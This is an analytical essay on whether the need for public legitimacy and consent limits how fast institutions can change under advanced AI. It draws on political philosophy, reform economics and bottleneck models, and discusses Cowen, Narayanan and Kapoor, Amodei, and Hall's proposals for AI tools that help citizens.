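# Public consent as a limit on how fast institutions can change under advanced AI

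## What legitimacy is and why it might limit the speed of change

Political legitimacy is an institution's right to make decisions for the people under it, or their belief that it has that right. A lack of legitimacy can delay a reform that is otherwise ready. Polish governments under communist rule knew that a more market-oriented economy required price rises, but the public resisted each of their several attempts at reform. By May 1990 a new government had taken over, and the president, Wojciech Jaruzelski, told the *Guardian* that with public confidence behind the new government "it is possible to demand sacrifices". *The Legitimation of Power* (Beetham 1991) retells this episode and argues that rulers without legitimacy can stop people from doing things but may still fail to get their cooperation. Jaruzelski had led the old regime and had his own reasons to blame the public's mood. Beetham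 claims only that missing legitimacy was part of the cause.

The need for public consent might limit how fast advanced AI can change a society. AI systems may eventually be able to design a tax code or a new regulator in an afternoon, but the people who have to live under it would still need to decide whether to accept it. If that decision takes some minimum time however capable AI becomes, then institutions can't change faster than that, and neither can anything in society that depends on new institutions.

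### Believing in a right and having one

*Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, treats why people put up with power as mainly a question for social science, and whether they should as mainly a question for philosophy. It notes that the two literatures overlap little.

In the descriptive sense, an institution is legitimate if the people subject to it believe it has the right to decide. The German sociologist Max Weber developed the standard account of this sense in the early twentieth century. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, he thought this belief makes an order more stable than self-interest or habit does, and that it comes from tradition, faith in a leader (charisma) or trust in the legality of the rules. These sources probably take very different amounts of time to produce legitimacy. A new institution can't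 draw on tradition until it has existed for decades, but a charismatic leader can gather a following quickly, and people who already trust their parliament may extend that trust to a new agency on the day the law passes. Weber's scheme therefore gives no reason to think acceptance is always slow.

An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to decide, whether or not people think it does. An authority can be effective without that right if it claims to rule and enough people go along. Whether the right itself takes time to acquire depends on the theory. John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without consent, express or tacit, so a new institution would have to wait for it. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves.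 On the face of it, a very good regulator could pass that test on its first day, before anybody had consented. Thomas Hobbes thought a promise of obedience was enough, even if people made it to a power that was threatening them. The moral case for a minimum time thus depends heavily on theories that put consent at the centre, and someone who prefers Raz has much less reason to accept it.

Beetham thinks Weber's definition has been an "almost unqualified disaster" for social science. If legitimacy is only a belief, and rulers can produce beliefs, then the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because of bad public relations, which he finds absurd. On his account power is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", a matter that an observer can check against public evidence without asking people whether they believe in it. He sets three conditions, each of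 which a system of power can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- The holders of power acquired it, and use it, according to established rules. A coup fails here.
- Beliefs that rulers and ruled share can justify those rules. The relevant beliefs concern where authority comes from, who is fit to hold it and whether it serves a general interest.
- The people under the power, or at least the most important of them, express consent in public acts such as voting, swearing an oath or concluding an agreement.

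A legislature can meet the first condition in days, and a government can meet the third by scheduling a referendum. If there is a minimum time, most of it has to come from the second condition, and only where the new rules clash with what people believe. Beetham gives the example of the British electoral system, which he argues was losing legitimacy because its results had drifted away from the shares of votes cast, although nobody's beliefs had shifted. By the same logic, an institution that fits existing beliefs doesn't need to wait for anyone to change their mind.

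### Consent, acceptance and acquiescence

Consent is agreement that people give knowingly and freely, in person, by vote or through representatives they have authorised. Workers consent to a pay deal their union negotiated when they vote for it. Acceptance is wider and covers anyone who goes along with an institution because they find it rightful or at least tolerable. If a voter opposed the governing party but pays its new tax because she believes an elected parliament may set taxes, she accepts the tax without having consented to it. Someone who goes along from habit, fear or lack of an alternative only acquiesces. Many people in Eastern Europe acquiesced in communist rule while a revolt was likely to bring a Soviet invasion, and the regimes collapsed soon after Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that the Soviet Union would not invade.

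People who pay a tax for different reasons can look the same from the outside. Beetham rejects the idea that people consent to power if they are not openly protesting against it. An observer who treats the absence of protest as consent will therefore date people's acceptance of a change too early.

Beetham's notion of consent is looser than the definition above. He counts an oath of allegiance as consent if the society treats such oaths as binding, even if the person swearing it had no choice of ruler or acted from self-interest. He also describes a change in whose consent matters. A conqueror could once bind a whole people by having their leaders pay homage in a ceremony. Nearly every state now claims to rule in the name of the people, so all the people must have the chance to express consent. Some of the delay in changing institutions therefore comes from this modern requirement, and rulers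 who abandoned popular sovereignty could in principle remove that delay.

### How a new institution earns support

The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support from diffuse support, a distinction he later restated in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (Easton, 1975). Specific support is approval of particular results, such as something a government has just done for people. Diffuse support is lasting goodwill that survives decisions people dislike. For example, someone may think a court got a case badly wrong and still defend the court. Institutions need diffuse support because they can't satisfy all the competing demands they face, and they act too slowly to keep everyone content. A new institution starts with little diffuse support and can survive few unpopular decisions until it has more.

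One hypothesis is that people acquire diffuse support in childhood and then keep it, so a new institution might have to wait for a new generation to gain it. *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation* tested this on West Germans whom researchers interviewed twice between 1974 and 1976, and found no evidence for it. The adults' attitudes to the political system responded to how satisfied they were with its performance. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, though a two-year study of one country is weak evidence about others.

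The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset gave the best-known account of where the goodwill comes from in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), which a Brazilian journal republished in translation as *Alguns requisitos sociais da democracia* (2012). He distinguished legitimacy from effectiveness, meaning how well a political system performs the basic functions of government in the eyes of most of its members and of powerful groups such as the army. An effective system can still lack legitimacy. Important parts of Germany's army, civil service and aristocracy rejected the Weimar Republic, however well it governed, because its symbols and values denied their own. But effectiveness that lasts over generations may turn into legitimacy, and Lipset thought that in the modern world such effectiveness mainly meant steady economic growth.

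His evidence is that in the 1930s, when governments everywhere stopped performing, the democracies with high legitimacy survived, while democracy collapsed in Germany, Austria and Spain. But he partly infers legitimacy from the outcome. He treats the French defeat of 1940, and the collaboration that followed, as proof that French democracy had low legitimacy all along. Judging legitimacy after the event can't tell us much about how long it takes to form, so his estimate of "generations" is best read as a historian's impression.

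Lipset also thinks new arrangements can gain legitimacy faster by borrowing it from old ones. Ten of the twelve stable democracies in Europe and the English-speaking world were monarchies, and he suggests that keeping the monarchy preserved the loyalty of the conservative groups who were losing power. The causation may also run the other way, since countries that avoided revolution for other reasons would have kept their kings. New arrangements with little legitimacy to borrow start out less secure. In *The First New Nation*, Lipset recalls that the early United States came close to failing, and complains that older countries expect new ones to do in a decade what took others a century or more.

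### AI takeoff and the slowest step

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the economy and society. Forecasts of its length range from months to decades, partly because some people have the start of the process in mind and others the end. A company can copy, test and replace its own software without outside permission, so progress in the lab depends mostly on computing power, talent and how long experiments take. A hospital that wants to use the same software for diagnosis may need a regulator's approval, staff who will work with it, patients who will tolerate it and a rule about who pays when it makes a mistake.

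A reform can move no faster than its slowest necessary step, the bottleneck, allows. Suppose a reform needs two years of technical design followed by three years of consultation, legislation and getting people used to the idea. AI that does the design a hundred times faster cuts that part to about a week, and the whole reform from five years to just over three. Making the design instantaneous would save only that last week. In general, if the design work would take time *W* without AI, AI makes it *s* times faster, and the human part takes time *H*, the total is *W*/*s* + *H*, which stays above *H* however large *s* grows.

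By this calculation, change could still come faster in two ways. AI might shorten *H*, for instance by helping people deliberate. Or people might start deliberating early, so that much of *H* has already passed when the technology arrives. For example, a country might already have debated driverless cars for ten years when good ones go on sale. Public acceptance also need not be the bottleneck. Factories and power plants take years to build, and for many changes construction may take longer than winning acceptance.

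Compressing many changes into a few years could also do harm that we would miss by adding up the time each one needs to win acceptance. Lipset argued that Western states became stable where they settled, one at a time, their major conflicts over the place of the church, the political rights of workers and the distribution of income. Where one conflict was still unresolved when the next began, people came to see an opponent's victory as a moral threat, and compromise became harder. If AI takeoff raised disputes about work, property and the powers of government all within a few years, they would pile up in the same way. This is an extrapolation from European history, but it is a reason to worry about pace even if each change could win acceptance quickly on its own.

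### What kind of limit a minimum time would be

People who believe in a minimum time point to three processes that seem to run at human pace:

- Experience: people judge an institution by how it treats them, and some of its conduct, such as how a pension scheme pays out, becomes visible only after years.
- Deliberation: people need time to hear of a proposal, argue about it and arrive at a view.
- Cohort replacement: public opinion shifts as older people die and younger people with other views become adults.

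Suppose a change needs ten years to win public consent. That could be a factual or a moral limit on its speed. If the limit is factual, nobody can make the change work sooner, because people would evade it, strike against it or vote it out. If the limit is moral, somebody could make the change work sooner but would have no right to. A factual limit slows AI takeoff whatever anyone intends, while a moral one slows it only as far as powerful people choose to respect it.

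Beetham's work helps explain when the factual limit holds. Legitimacy matters to rulers to the extent that they depend on their subordinates' cooperation and quality of work. Slave owners and early factory owners could do without it, since the work needed little skill and replacements were plentiful. Many pre-modern states could ignore what most of their subjects believed because they dealt only with local chiefs. Modern states need taxes, soldiers and a great deal of willing cooperation, and industrial employers turned to collective bargaining partly because they had come to need better work. AI that does the work would remove some of this dependence. The factual limit might then weaken as AI improves, while the moral limit stayed the same.

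The question is whether some institutional changes require a minimum amount of time that more capable AI cannot reduce, which changes those are, and whether making them faster would be impossible or only illegitimate. One view is that this minimum exists, another is that institutions can earn acceptance much faster than they have in the past, and a third is that persuasion or force can replace that acceptance.

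## The view that acceptance sets a minimum time

Several writers who expect AI to become very capable also expect people to slow its effects. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks human bottlenecks will keep economic growth close to its usual rate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think organisations will need decades to absorb AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects much faster change but counts human constraints among its limits. Most of what they say is about inertia in general, such as regulation, committees, habits and the work of reorganising a firm. Only small parts concern whether people accept an institution's right to decide, so anyone arguing from legitimacy has to assemble the argument from those parts.

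### Cowen on human bottlenecks

Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that human bottlenecks matter more as AI becomes more productive. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would still get new drugs only as fast as the US Food and Drug Administration approved them. Cowen also lists slow adopters, workers who hate AI and energy shortages as obstacles. He adds that in some kinds of teamwork the worst performer sets the level for everybody. In such teams of people and AI systems, he expects the worst performer will soon be a person, so most of the extra intelligence will be wasted.

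Cowen also argues that the slow sectors are large enough to limit growth. When productivity rises quickly in one part of an economy, the parts that don't improve become relatively more expensive and take up a growing share of spending, which economists call cost disease. In a talk reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he estimated that government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits make up 40% to 50% of US GDP and will be "very slow to adjust". He therefore expects AI to raise growth from 2% to 2.5% a year, while some people in Silicon Valley talk of 20% or 40%. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that competitors would take about 30 years to replace the institutions that fail to use AI.

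Slow sectors alone can't explain Cowen's forecast of 2.5% growth. If half the economy kept growing at 2% and the other half grew at 20%, the whole would at first grow at 11%. For total growth to be 2.5%, the fast half would have to grow at only 3%. Cost disease would lower the 11% over time, because the fast half's share of spending would shrink, but Cowen must also think that bottlenecks hold back the firms that adopt AI eagerly. He calls the half-point increase "very much a guess". He bases it partly on the fact that American growth has stayed near 2% through centuries of new technology, which he admits he can't fully explain.

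Patel objected that AI could supply barbershops and restaurants with as many workers as it supplies to Google, so the slow sectors need not stay slow. Cowen answered that cost disease is one case of a more general rule that when one input becomes plentiful, the others become more binding. He pointed out that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it isn't scarce. This is a good example of a limit that more intelligence doesn't remove, but it has little to do with consent, since presumably hardly anyone there objects to clean water.

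Cowen comes closest to an argument from legitimacy later in the same interview. When Patel asked what the bottlenecks were, he answered "Humans". He expects much more opposition once AI visibly changes the world, from people who can see its benefits but brought up their children for a different kind of life and will say "I don't want this". He predicts a "massive fight" and declines to predict who will win. These opponents would be refusing to accept the change, whereas a slow university committee may have no objection to it. Cowen gives a reason to expect resistance, but he doesn't say how long the fight would last, so he doesn't show that there is a minimum time.

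### Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of adoption

AI's transformative effects will arrive over decades, according to Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, breaks their account into steps, each of which depends on the ones before it:

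1. Invention: researchers find new methods, such as a new way of training models.
2. Innovation: developers turn the methods into products.
3. Adoption: individuals, teams and firms choose to use the products.
4. Diffusion: organisations, laws and norms change to support that use.

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan puts the claim as "Adoption happens at human speed". He notes that about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but one estimate finds that they use it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He argues that slow adoption also slows invention, because AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which is why self-driving cars took decades.

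Anthropic (2025) reports faster adoption. The share of American employees who report using AI at work doubled from 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. Both accounts can be right, because Anthropic counts users and the other account counts hours. Neither is much evidence of how fast laws and norms can change, because an employee can start using a chatbot with hardly anyone's agreement, while a new liability law needs a majority in parliament and a public willing to tolerate it.

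Narayanan and Kapoor argue from inertia, and legitimacy enters their argument only where laws and norms have to change. In a slide on how governments might avoid both hasty adoption and runaway bureaucracy, Narayanan does ask whether legitimacy comes "from procedures or competence". The answer affects the minimum time. If competence is enough, an excellent AI-assisted agency might earn its authority quickly, but if people care about procedure, the agency has to go through the hearings and votes however good its decisions are.

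*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the reply from people who expect fast diffusion. Highly capable systems might adapt themselves to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, which no earlier technology could do. This is a good answer to the argument from inertia. If a hospital is slow because nobody has time to redesign its procedures, an AI system that redesigns them removes the cause of the delay. The reply is weaker when patients don't want AI making decisions about them. The same review lists organised opposition, such as movements for a moratorium, as something that could slow change independently of technical capability. The argument from legitimacy may therefore apply to fewer changes than the argument from inertia, but better AI does less to weaken it.

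### Amodei's five limiting factors

An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, uses this example to ask what else a task needs once intelligence is plentiful, and lists five factors:

- The speed of the outside world: cells, hardware and people respond at their own pace.
- The need for data: particle physicists lack observations more than they lack cleverness.
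- Intrinsic complexity: even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from humans: laws, people's willingness to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light.

He does write that a large project may have an "irreducible minimum" duration that more intelligence can't reduce. But he says this when discussing the speed of the outside world, and his example is a cure for cancer, which has to wait for a series of experiments.

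It is easy to mistake a physical limit on drug approval for a human one. Cowen treats the FDA as a human bottleneck. Amodei agrees that bureaucracy delays clinical trials, but thinks much of the delay comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID, by contrast, in nine months. To the extent that Amodei is right, better drugs would shorten trials even if attitudes to regulators stayed the same, and the years a drug now spends in trials are a poor measure of how long acceptance takes.

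Some of the human constraints Amodei describes are moral. He says an aligned AI, one that has the goals people intended, would not break laws or harm people to get things done faster. He doesn't think it is "ethically okay" to coerce people who refuse AI's benefits, and he wants poorer countries to adopt AI-designed economic policy only in ways that respect their self-determination. These principles are the closest any of the four writers comes to normative legitimacy, but they restrain only the people and AI systems that share them.

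He also observes that individuals eventually adopt most health and consumer technologies, despite their complaints. The technologies that stay blocked, such as nuclear power, tend to be ones that societies decide on collectively. If he is right, acceptance is most likely to set a minimum time for changes that need a collective decision, which is also where legitimacy matters most.

A footnote to the essay seems to go further. Amodei forecasts that AI could pack 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, and he expects some readers to find his predictions tame. He replies that tame is good for society because "there's only so much change people can handle at once", and that his pace is probably close to the most society can absorb "without extreme turbulence". This limit on pace is separate from legitimacy, because people could find every change rightful and still be overwhelmed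 by the number. Society could also exceed the limit if it was prepared to suffer the turbulence. Amodei states the footnote's claim as an opinion, without evidence, and elsewhere in the essay he expects intelligence to find ways around many human constraints over time.

Cowen responded to the essay in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), where he said he sees human imperfections and current institutional and legal constraints as "more binding than Dario does". Amodei expects biology to speed up about tenfold, while Cowen told Patel that a drug that used to take 20 years might take 10. Both believe in human bottlenecks, but they differ widely on how much those bottlenecks slow progress.

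### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out a full argument from legitimacy to a minimum time. It would go roughly like this:

1. A new institution works as intended only if the people under it accept it.
2. People come to accept an institution only through lived time, meaning years in which they see how it treats them, argue about it, or give way to a younger generation.
3. More capable AI does not speed up lived time.
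4. So a new institution needs a minimum time that more capable AI cannot shorten.

The argument also has a moral version, in which premise 1 is that an institution has the *right* to decide only if people accept it. The two versions need separate defences, because a moral defence of the premise does not show that AI takeoff will in fact be slow.

Premise 2 contains the word "only", so a single institution that gained wide acceptance within weeks would refute it as it stands. Its defenders would do better to restrict it to changes that conflict with what people already believe, but the minimum time would then apply only to those changes.

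Premise 3 holds only if acceptance depends on how much time passes and not just on what happens in that time. AI cannot shorten a year, but it might fit more into one, such as more trials of a policy or more conversations about it. The premise clearly holds for cohort replacement, because people grow older at the same rate with or without AI. AI might even slow cohort replacement. Amodei thinks AI-assisted medicine could double the human lifespan to about 150 years, and if people lived that long, their opinions would remain in the electorate for longer. The premise is partly true for experience. Nobody can watch a pension scheme pay out for 20 years in less than 20 years, but people can see how a new tax office treats them in its first season. The premise is weakest for deliberation, where people mainly need information and a chance to argue.

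The conclusion implies a slow AI takeoff only if the transformation depends on new institutions of this kind. Some of it won't, since a company can automate its accounts under existing law. Many such changes could add up to a different economy before any legislature voted on it.

### A ten-year reform

Suppose a pension reform would take ten years without AI, four for design and administration and six for winning acceptance. If AI does the design and administration 100 times faster, the four years become 0.04 years, or about two weeks. The reform then takes 6.04 years, so it is about 1.7 times as fast as before. Winning acceptance one year sooner would save far more time than any further improvement in the AI.

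Most of this result comes from the split between four years and six. If the same reform needed nine years of design and administration and one of acceptance, AI would cut the total from ten years to 1.09, making the reform about nine times as fast. The figures are invented, so defenders of a minimum time need evidence about how long acceptance takes before they can show that real reforms resemble the first case more than the second.

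AI would save no time if the public debate opened on the day the design work started, because the reform would take six years either way. Whether the debate and the design work can overlap depends on what people need to see before they make up their minds. They can debate whether to raise the retirement age before anyone has drafted a bill, but they can't judge how fairly the new pension office treats them until it opens.

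A minimum time for one reform also doesn't limit how many reforms a country can attempt at once. If people could consider 50 reforms side by side, all 50 would be in place after just over six years. Amodei expects something similar in biology, where each line of experiments has an unavoidable delay but laboratories can run many in parallel. He suggests in a footnote that societies are less flexible. If the public could consider only five large reforms at a time, 50 of them would take ten rounds of about six years, or 60 years. Limited public attention would then slow an AI-driven transformation far more than the minimum time for any single reform, but the four premises don't include this limit.

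### What the calculation assumes about substitutes

Economists have a standard formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution, for asking how far a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one:

Y = (aI^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of institutional change compared with today's, I is intelligence, L is acceptance, and a is the weight on intelligence. The exponent r measures how easily one input can replace the other. If a = 0.5, r = −1 and L = 1, then Y is 1 when I is 1. Raising I to 100 raises Y to 1.98, and with unlimited intelligence Y only reaches 2. The ten-year reform is the same calculation with a = 0.4, the share of the time that design and administration originally took. Assuming that the parts of a reform must run strictly one after the other therefore means assuming that r = −1.

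If r is above 0, intelligence can make up for missing acceptance and there is no ceiling. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a model of how AI affects ageing economies, uses a baseline elasticity of 2 between human labour and AI capital, which corresponds to r = 0.5. Acceptance could be much harder to replace than labour. The table shows how much the result depends on r when a = 0.5 and L = 1.

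| r | Elasticity of substitution | Y when I = 100 | Y when I is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

The pace of change has a ceiling whenever r is below 0, but at r = −0.1 that ceiling is more than a thousand times today's pace, which is too high to be a serious limit on AI takeoff. Defenders of the view therefore have to show both that institutions need some acceptance and that a little acceptance can't support much change.

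Cowen's general claim doesn't show that acceptance sets a maximum pace. He told Patel that as intelligence becomes plentiful, the other constraints become more important and extra intelligence becomes less valuable. Both also happen at r = 0.5, where there is no ceiling. As I rises from 1 to 100, the gain from a small increase in acceptance goes from 0.5 to 2.75 per unit, while the gain from a small increase in intelligence falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. Human bottlenecks could therefore keep growing more important without setting a maximum pace. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines bottlenecks broadly enough to cover both cases. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task or the value of a little more of it.

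Growth economists disagree about the same point. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) repeats the standard result that rapid progress in some tasks can't sustain growth while essential tasks lag behind. In AI research, a shortage of human labour could lower the value of extra computing power, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which surveys this literature, also describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

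That escape requires a machine to take over the lagging task. AI can draft a pension law and answer every question about it, but if AI also accepted the law, the pensioners still would not have accepted it. In the moral version of the argument, then, acceptance has no substitute. The factual version is less secure, because an institution needs people's cooperation to function, and acceptance is only one way of getting it. Payment, habit and fear also produce cooperation, and machines that do the work reduce how much cooperation the institution needs.

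## The view that acceptance can be earned much faster

People may have been slow to accept past reforms because governments explained them badly, took years to deliver small benefits, and consulted the public through hearings that few could attend. Advanced AI could improve all of this without deceiving or forcing anyone. A new institution would still need public acceptance, but might earn it in a fraction of the usual time. Four things could help: benefits that arrive sooner, trials before a reform becomes permanent, compensation for the losers funded by faster growth, and better tools for citizens and their representatives.

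Amodei counts human constraints among the limits on what AI can do, but he expects that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", even if they never disappear. He gives the example of clinical trials, where AI might help improve the trial system, help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or improve the science until fewer human trials are needed. He adds that AI should do this only within ethical limits.

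New jurisdictions avoid the need to change anyone's mind, because they gather people who already agree. Ten thousand volunteers could settle in a town with permissive rules for drug trials even if the rest of the country still objected to those rules. That would speed up medicine, since a drug that works in the town should work elsewhere, and good results might persuade some of the objectors. A new jurisdiction would do much less to speed up changes to a national tax or pension system, which has to cover the objectors too. Amodei himself is less confident about economic development and governance than about biology, and he thinks governments won't and shouldn't hand their economic policy to an AI.

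### Benefits that arrive sooner

Market reforms in poorer countries give some idea of how fast benefits can appear. Rodrik (1996), in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, reviewed the research and concluded that policies that work do become popular, "but only eventually". Chile's military government introduced free-market policies after 1973, and voters endorsed them in the 1989 presidential election. Chile held no free presidential election in between, so the sixteen years are a poor measure of how long people took to accept the policies. Economic benefits usually came sooner. Rodrik cites a comparison of countries that took World Bank adjustment loans, which found that reform raised growth by an average of two percentage points within two or three years.

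AI might make some benefits visible in weeks. Amodei imagines a system that gets each person everything the government legally owes them and helps them comply with confusing rules. He thinks poor services are a major source of cynicism, because people judge public institutions by their dealings with the tax or driving licence office. He gives no evidence of how much trust better services would win. The West German interviews of the 1970s offer a little evidence, since within two years people's attitudes to the political system changed along with their satisfaction.

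Quick benefits can also win support for policies that are about to fail. After Alan García became president of Peru in 1985, his government raised wages, subsidised consumption and froze prices, and his popularity soared for two years. Real wages rose by almost a quarter between 1985 and 1987. By 1989 they had fallen to little more than a third of their 1987 level, and Peru was close to hyperinflation. Peruvians had given García what Easton calls specific support, and two good years were not long enough to show whether his policies could last.

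### Trying a reform before adopting it

If good reforms pay off within a few years, it is odd that people who stand to gain so often oppose them. Rodrik and Raquel Fernandez had already proposed that people often can't tell in advance whether they will gain, which lets Rodrik avoid assuming that voters are short-sighted. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) models voters who are rational, indifferent to risk and aware of how many people will gain. A majority of them can still reject a reform that a majority would later want to keep.

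Rodrik's 1996 paper illustrates this with 100 voters. A reform would give 51 of them 5 zlotys each and cost the other 49 one zloty each, for a net gain of 206. Suppose 49 voters know they will gain. The other 51 know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of these 51 therefore expects to receive

(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 ≈ −0.76 zlotys

and votes no, so the reform fails by 51 votes to 49. If it had somehow gone through, the two lucky voters would have discovered their gains, and a majority of 51 would have voted to keep it.

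Uncertainty can also make voters too hopeful. In an example from the 1991 paper, 30% of people gain 0.3 each and 70% lose 0.067 each. Nine in ten don't know which group they will be in, and each of them expects to gain 0.015, so the reform passes even though most people will lose from it. The losers then know who they are and can repeal it. But when voters wrongly reject a reform, nobody finds out who would have gained, so they go on rejecting it. Because only the first mistake can be discovered and reversed, the model predicts a bias toward the status quo.

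A trial can correct a mistaken rejection, because people learn how they fare before the change becomes permanent. In the 100-voter example, only two people need to discover that they gain from the change. The history of trade reform fits the model. In South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, business groups opposed liberalisation beforehand and became its strongest defenders afterwards. But authoritarian governments imposed those reforms, so the cases are evidence that experience changes minds but don't show how to get consent first. *What Drives Opposition to Economic Reforms*, a study of privatisation in India, also finds that uncertainty explains opposition beforehand, even where the affected voters end up supporting the policy.

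Voters might reject the trial too. In the 100-voter example, the 51 uncertain voters would expect to lose during a nationwide trial and would know that a majority would make the reform permanent afterwards, so they would have as much reason to vote against the trial as against the reform itself. A trial in one town could avoid this problem if it showed people elsewhere which jobs and skills do well under the reform. An elected government could also avoid it by starting a trial on its own authority, as when Stockholm tried out a congestion charge before holding a referendum on it. AI might even make some trials unnecessary. If it could reliably tell each of the 100 voters how they would fare, the reform would pass by 51 to 49 without a trial. The same forecasts would lead voters to reject the disappointing reform in the other example before it did any harm.

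Trials also need time. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, workers have to pay for retraining before they learn how well they would do in a growing industry. Few will pay if the reform may end next year, so voters can reject a temporary reform that they would accept as a permanent one. A longer trial reduces this problem but makes the final vote harder to interpret. A published comment on the model, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), argues that people move into the activities a reform rewards and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known exactly how it would affect them. A vote to continue after five years may therefore partly reflect how hard it would be to go back.

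### Compensation from faster growth

Even after a successful trial, 49 of the 100 voters are worse off. The winners could easily afford to compensate them, but Fernandez and Rodrik note that a promise to do so may not be credible, because once the reform is in place the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying. Payment in advance would be more convincing. Giving each of the 51 uncertain voters 0.8 zlotys before the vote would cost about 41 zlotys, a fifth of the net gain, and would turn their expected loss into a small expected gain. The government would have to find that money before the reform had produced anything, but it would have the money if AI had already raised growth and tax revenue.

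Growth might also make redistribution less contentious. Rodrik measures the political difficulty of a reform by how much income it shifts between groups for every peso of income it adds. For the removal of an import tariff, the ratio is roughly

1 / (μεt)

where t is the tariff rate, μ is the share of the affected imports in domestic consumption, and ε is how strongly demand for imports responds to their price. With t = 0.5, μ = 0.2 and ε = 2, five pesos change hands for each peso gained. If the same package also ends a severe inflation and so raises everyone's income by 10%, the ratio falls well below one. Rodrik uses this to explain how Latin American governments got trade reforms through during the crises of the 1980s.

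An AI-driven boom could win quick acceptance for a reform, as the end of inflation did in Latin America, but only if people had to accept the reform to get the boom. The Latin American governments offered lower inflation and reform as a single package. If AI makes people richer whether or not they accept a new institution, they can enjoy the growth and still refuse the institution.

Faster growth can also produce more losers, and sooner. Suppose AI eliminates a fifth of all jobs. With careers of 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. If the jobs disappear over 20 years, employers can manage the 1% annual loss by not replacing some retirees. If they disappear over four years, the annual loss is 5%, twice the retirement rate, and many people lose their jobs in mid-career. In *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, Gilson (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a political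 economist at Stanford, warns of "jobless prosperity", in which mass job losses during a boom provoke a populist backlash against AI.

Something similar may have happened in Poland, which began its rapid market reforms in January 1990. According to Rodrik, the political scientist Adam Przeworski found that public support stayed high until May and then fell significantly. Przeworski blames rising unemployment and a lack of social protection. Rodrik finds the link to unemployment plausible but the statistics unconvincing, since they use at most 20 observations. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, who advised the Polish government, disputes the claim about social protection and says social spending rose from 10% of GNP in 1990 to 21% in 1993. If he is right, a great deal of compensation did not save the reformers from losing the September 1993 election to the former communists, who left most of the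 reforms in place.

In a later essay, Amodei announces a policy framework for job displacement that Anthropic intends to back with substantial funds. People who expect to lose their jobs may reasonably wait until the money is provided before they accept the change.

### Better tools for citizens and representatives

Voters might also resist reform because they systematically underestimate its benefits. Bet On It's *Rodrik and Economic Policy Reform* criticises Rodrik for refusing on principle to consider this possibility. If voters do underestimate the benefits, better information could speed up acceptance without a trial of the reform, provided people believed the information.

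Hall has a detailed proposal for supplying such information, which he sets out in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. By political superintelligence he means AI tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see the facts, understand trade-offs, contest power and act more effectively. He wants to build institutions faster, not to slow AI down. Society needed about two centuries to work through the disruption that followed the printing press, he writes, and probably can't afford that long again. His proposal has three layers:

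- Information: AI helps voters and governments understand problems. Hall cites research on American newspapers, which found that closer coverage led to better-informed voters, less partisan voting and harder-working legislators.
- Representation: each citizen has an AI delegate that follows council meetings, comments on proposed regulations, keeps track of elected representatives and suggests how to vote.
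- Governance: binding rules make AI companies' systems answer to the people who use them.

AI delegates could make public consultation much less clumsy. A nurse who works nights could object to the closure of a clinic through a delegate, without attending a hearing. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf, because human attention limits how much people can deliberate. If people knowingly authorise an agent to agree to things for them, its agreement might count as consent, much as a union's signature can. But someone who never followed the debate may still find the result intolerable once it affects them. Delegated deliberation could therefore produce consent within an afternoon, even if people take much longer to accept the result or never do.

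Hall's own tests give reasons for caution. AI recommendations on shareholder votes matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in the wording of a proposal could reverse them. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they had access to the party's website but to few established newspapers. When Hall asked a group of AI agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and did almost nothing else. He regards all of these as solvable design problems. He discloses consulting income from Meta, which develops AI models.

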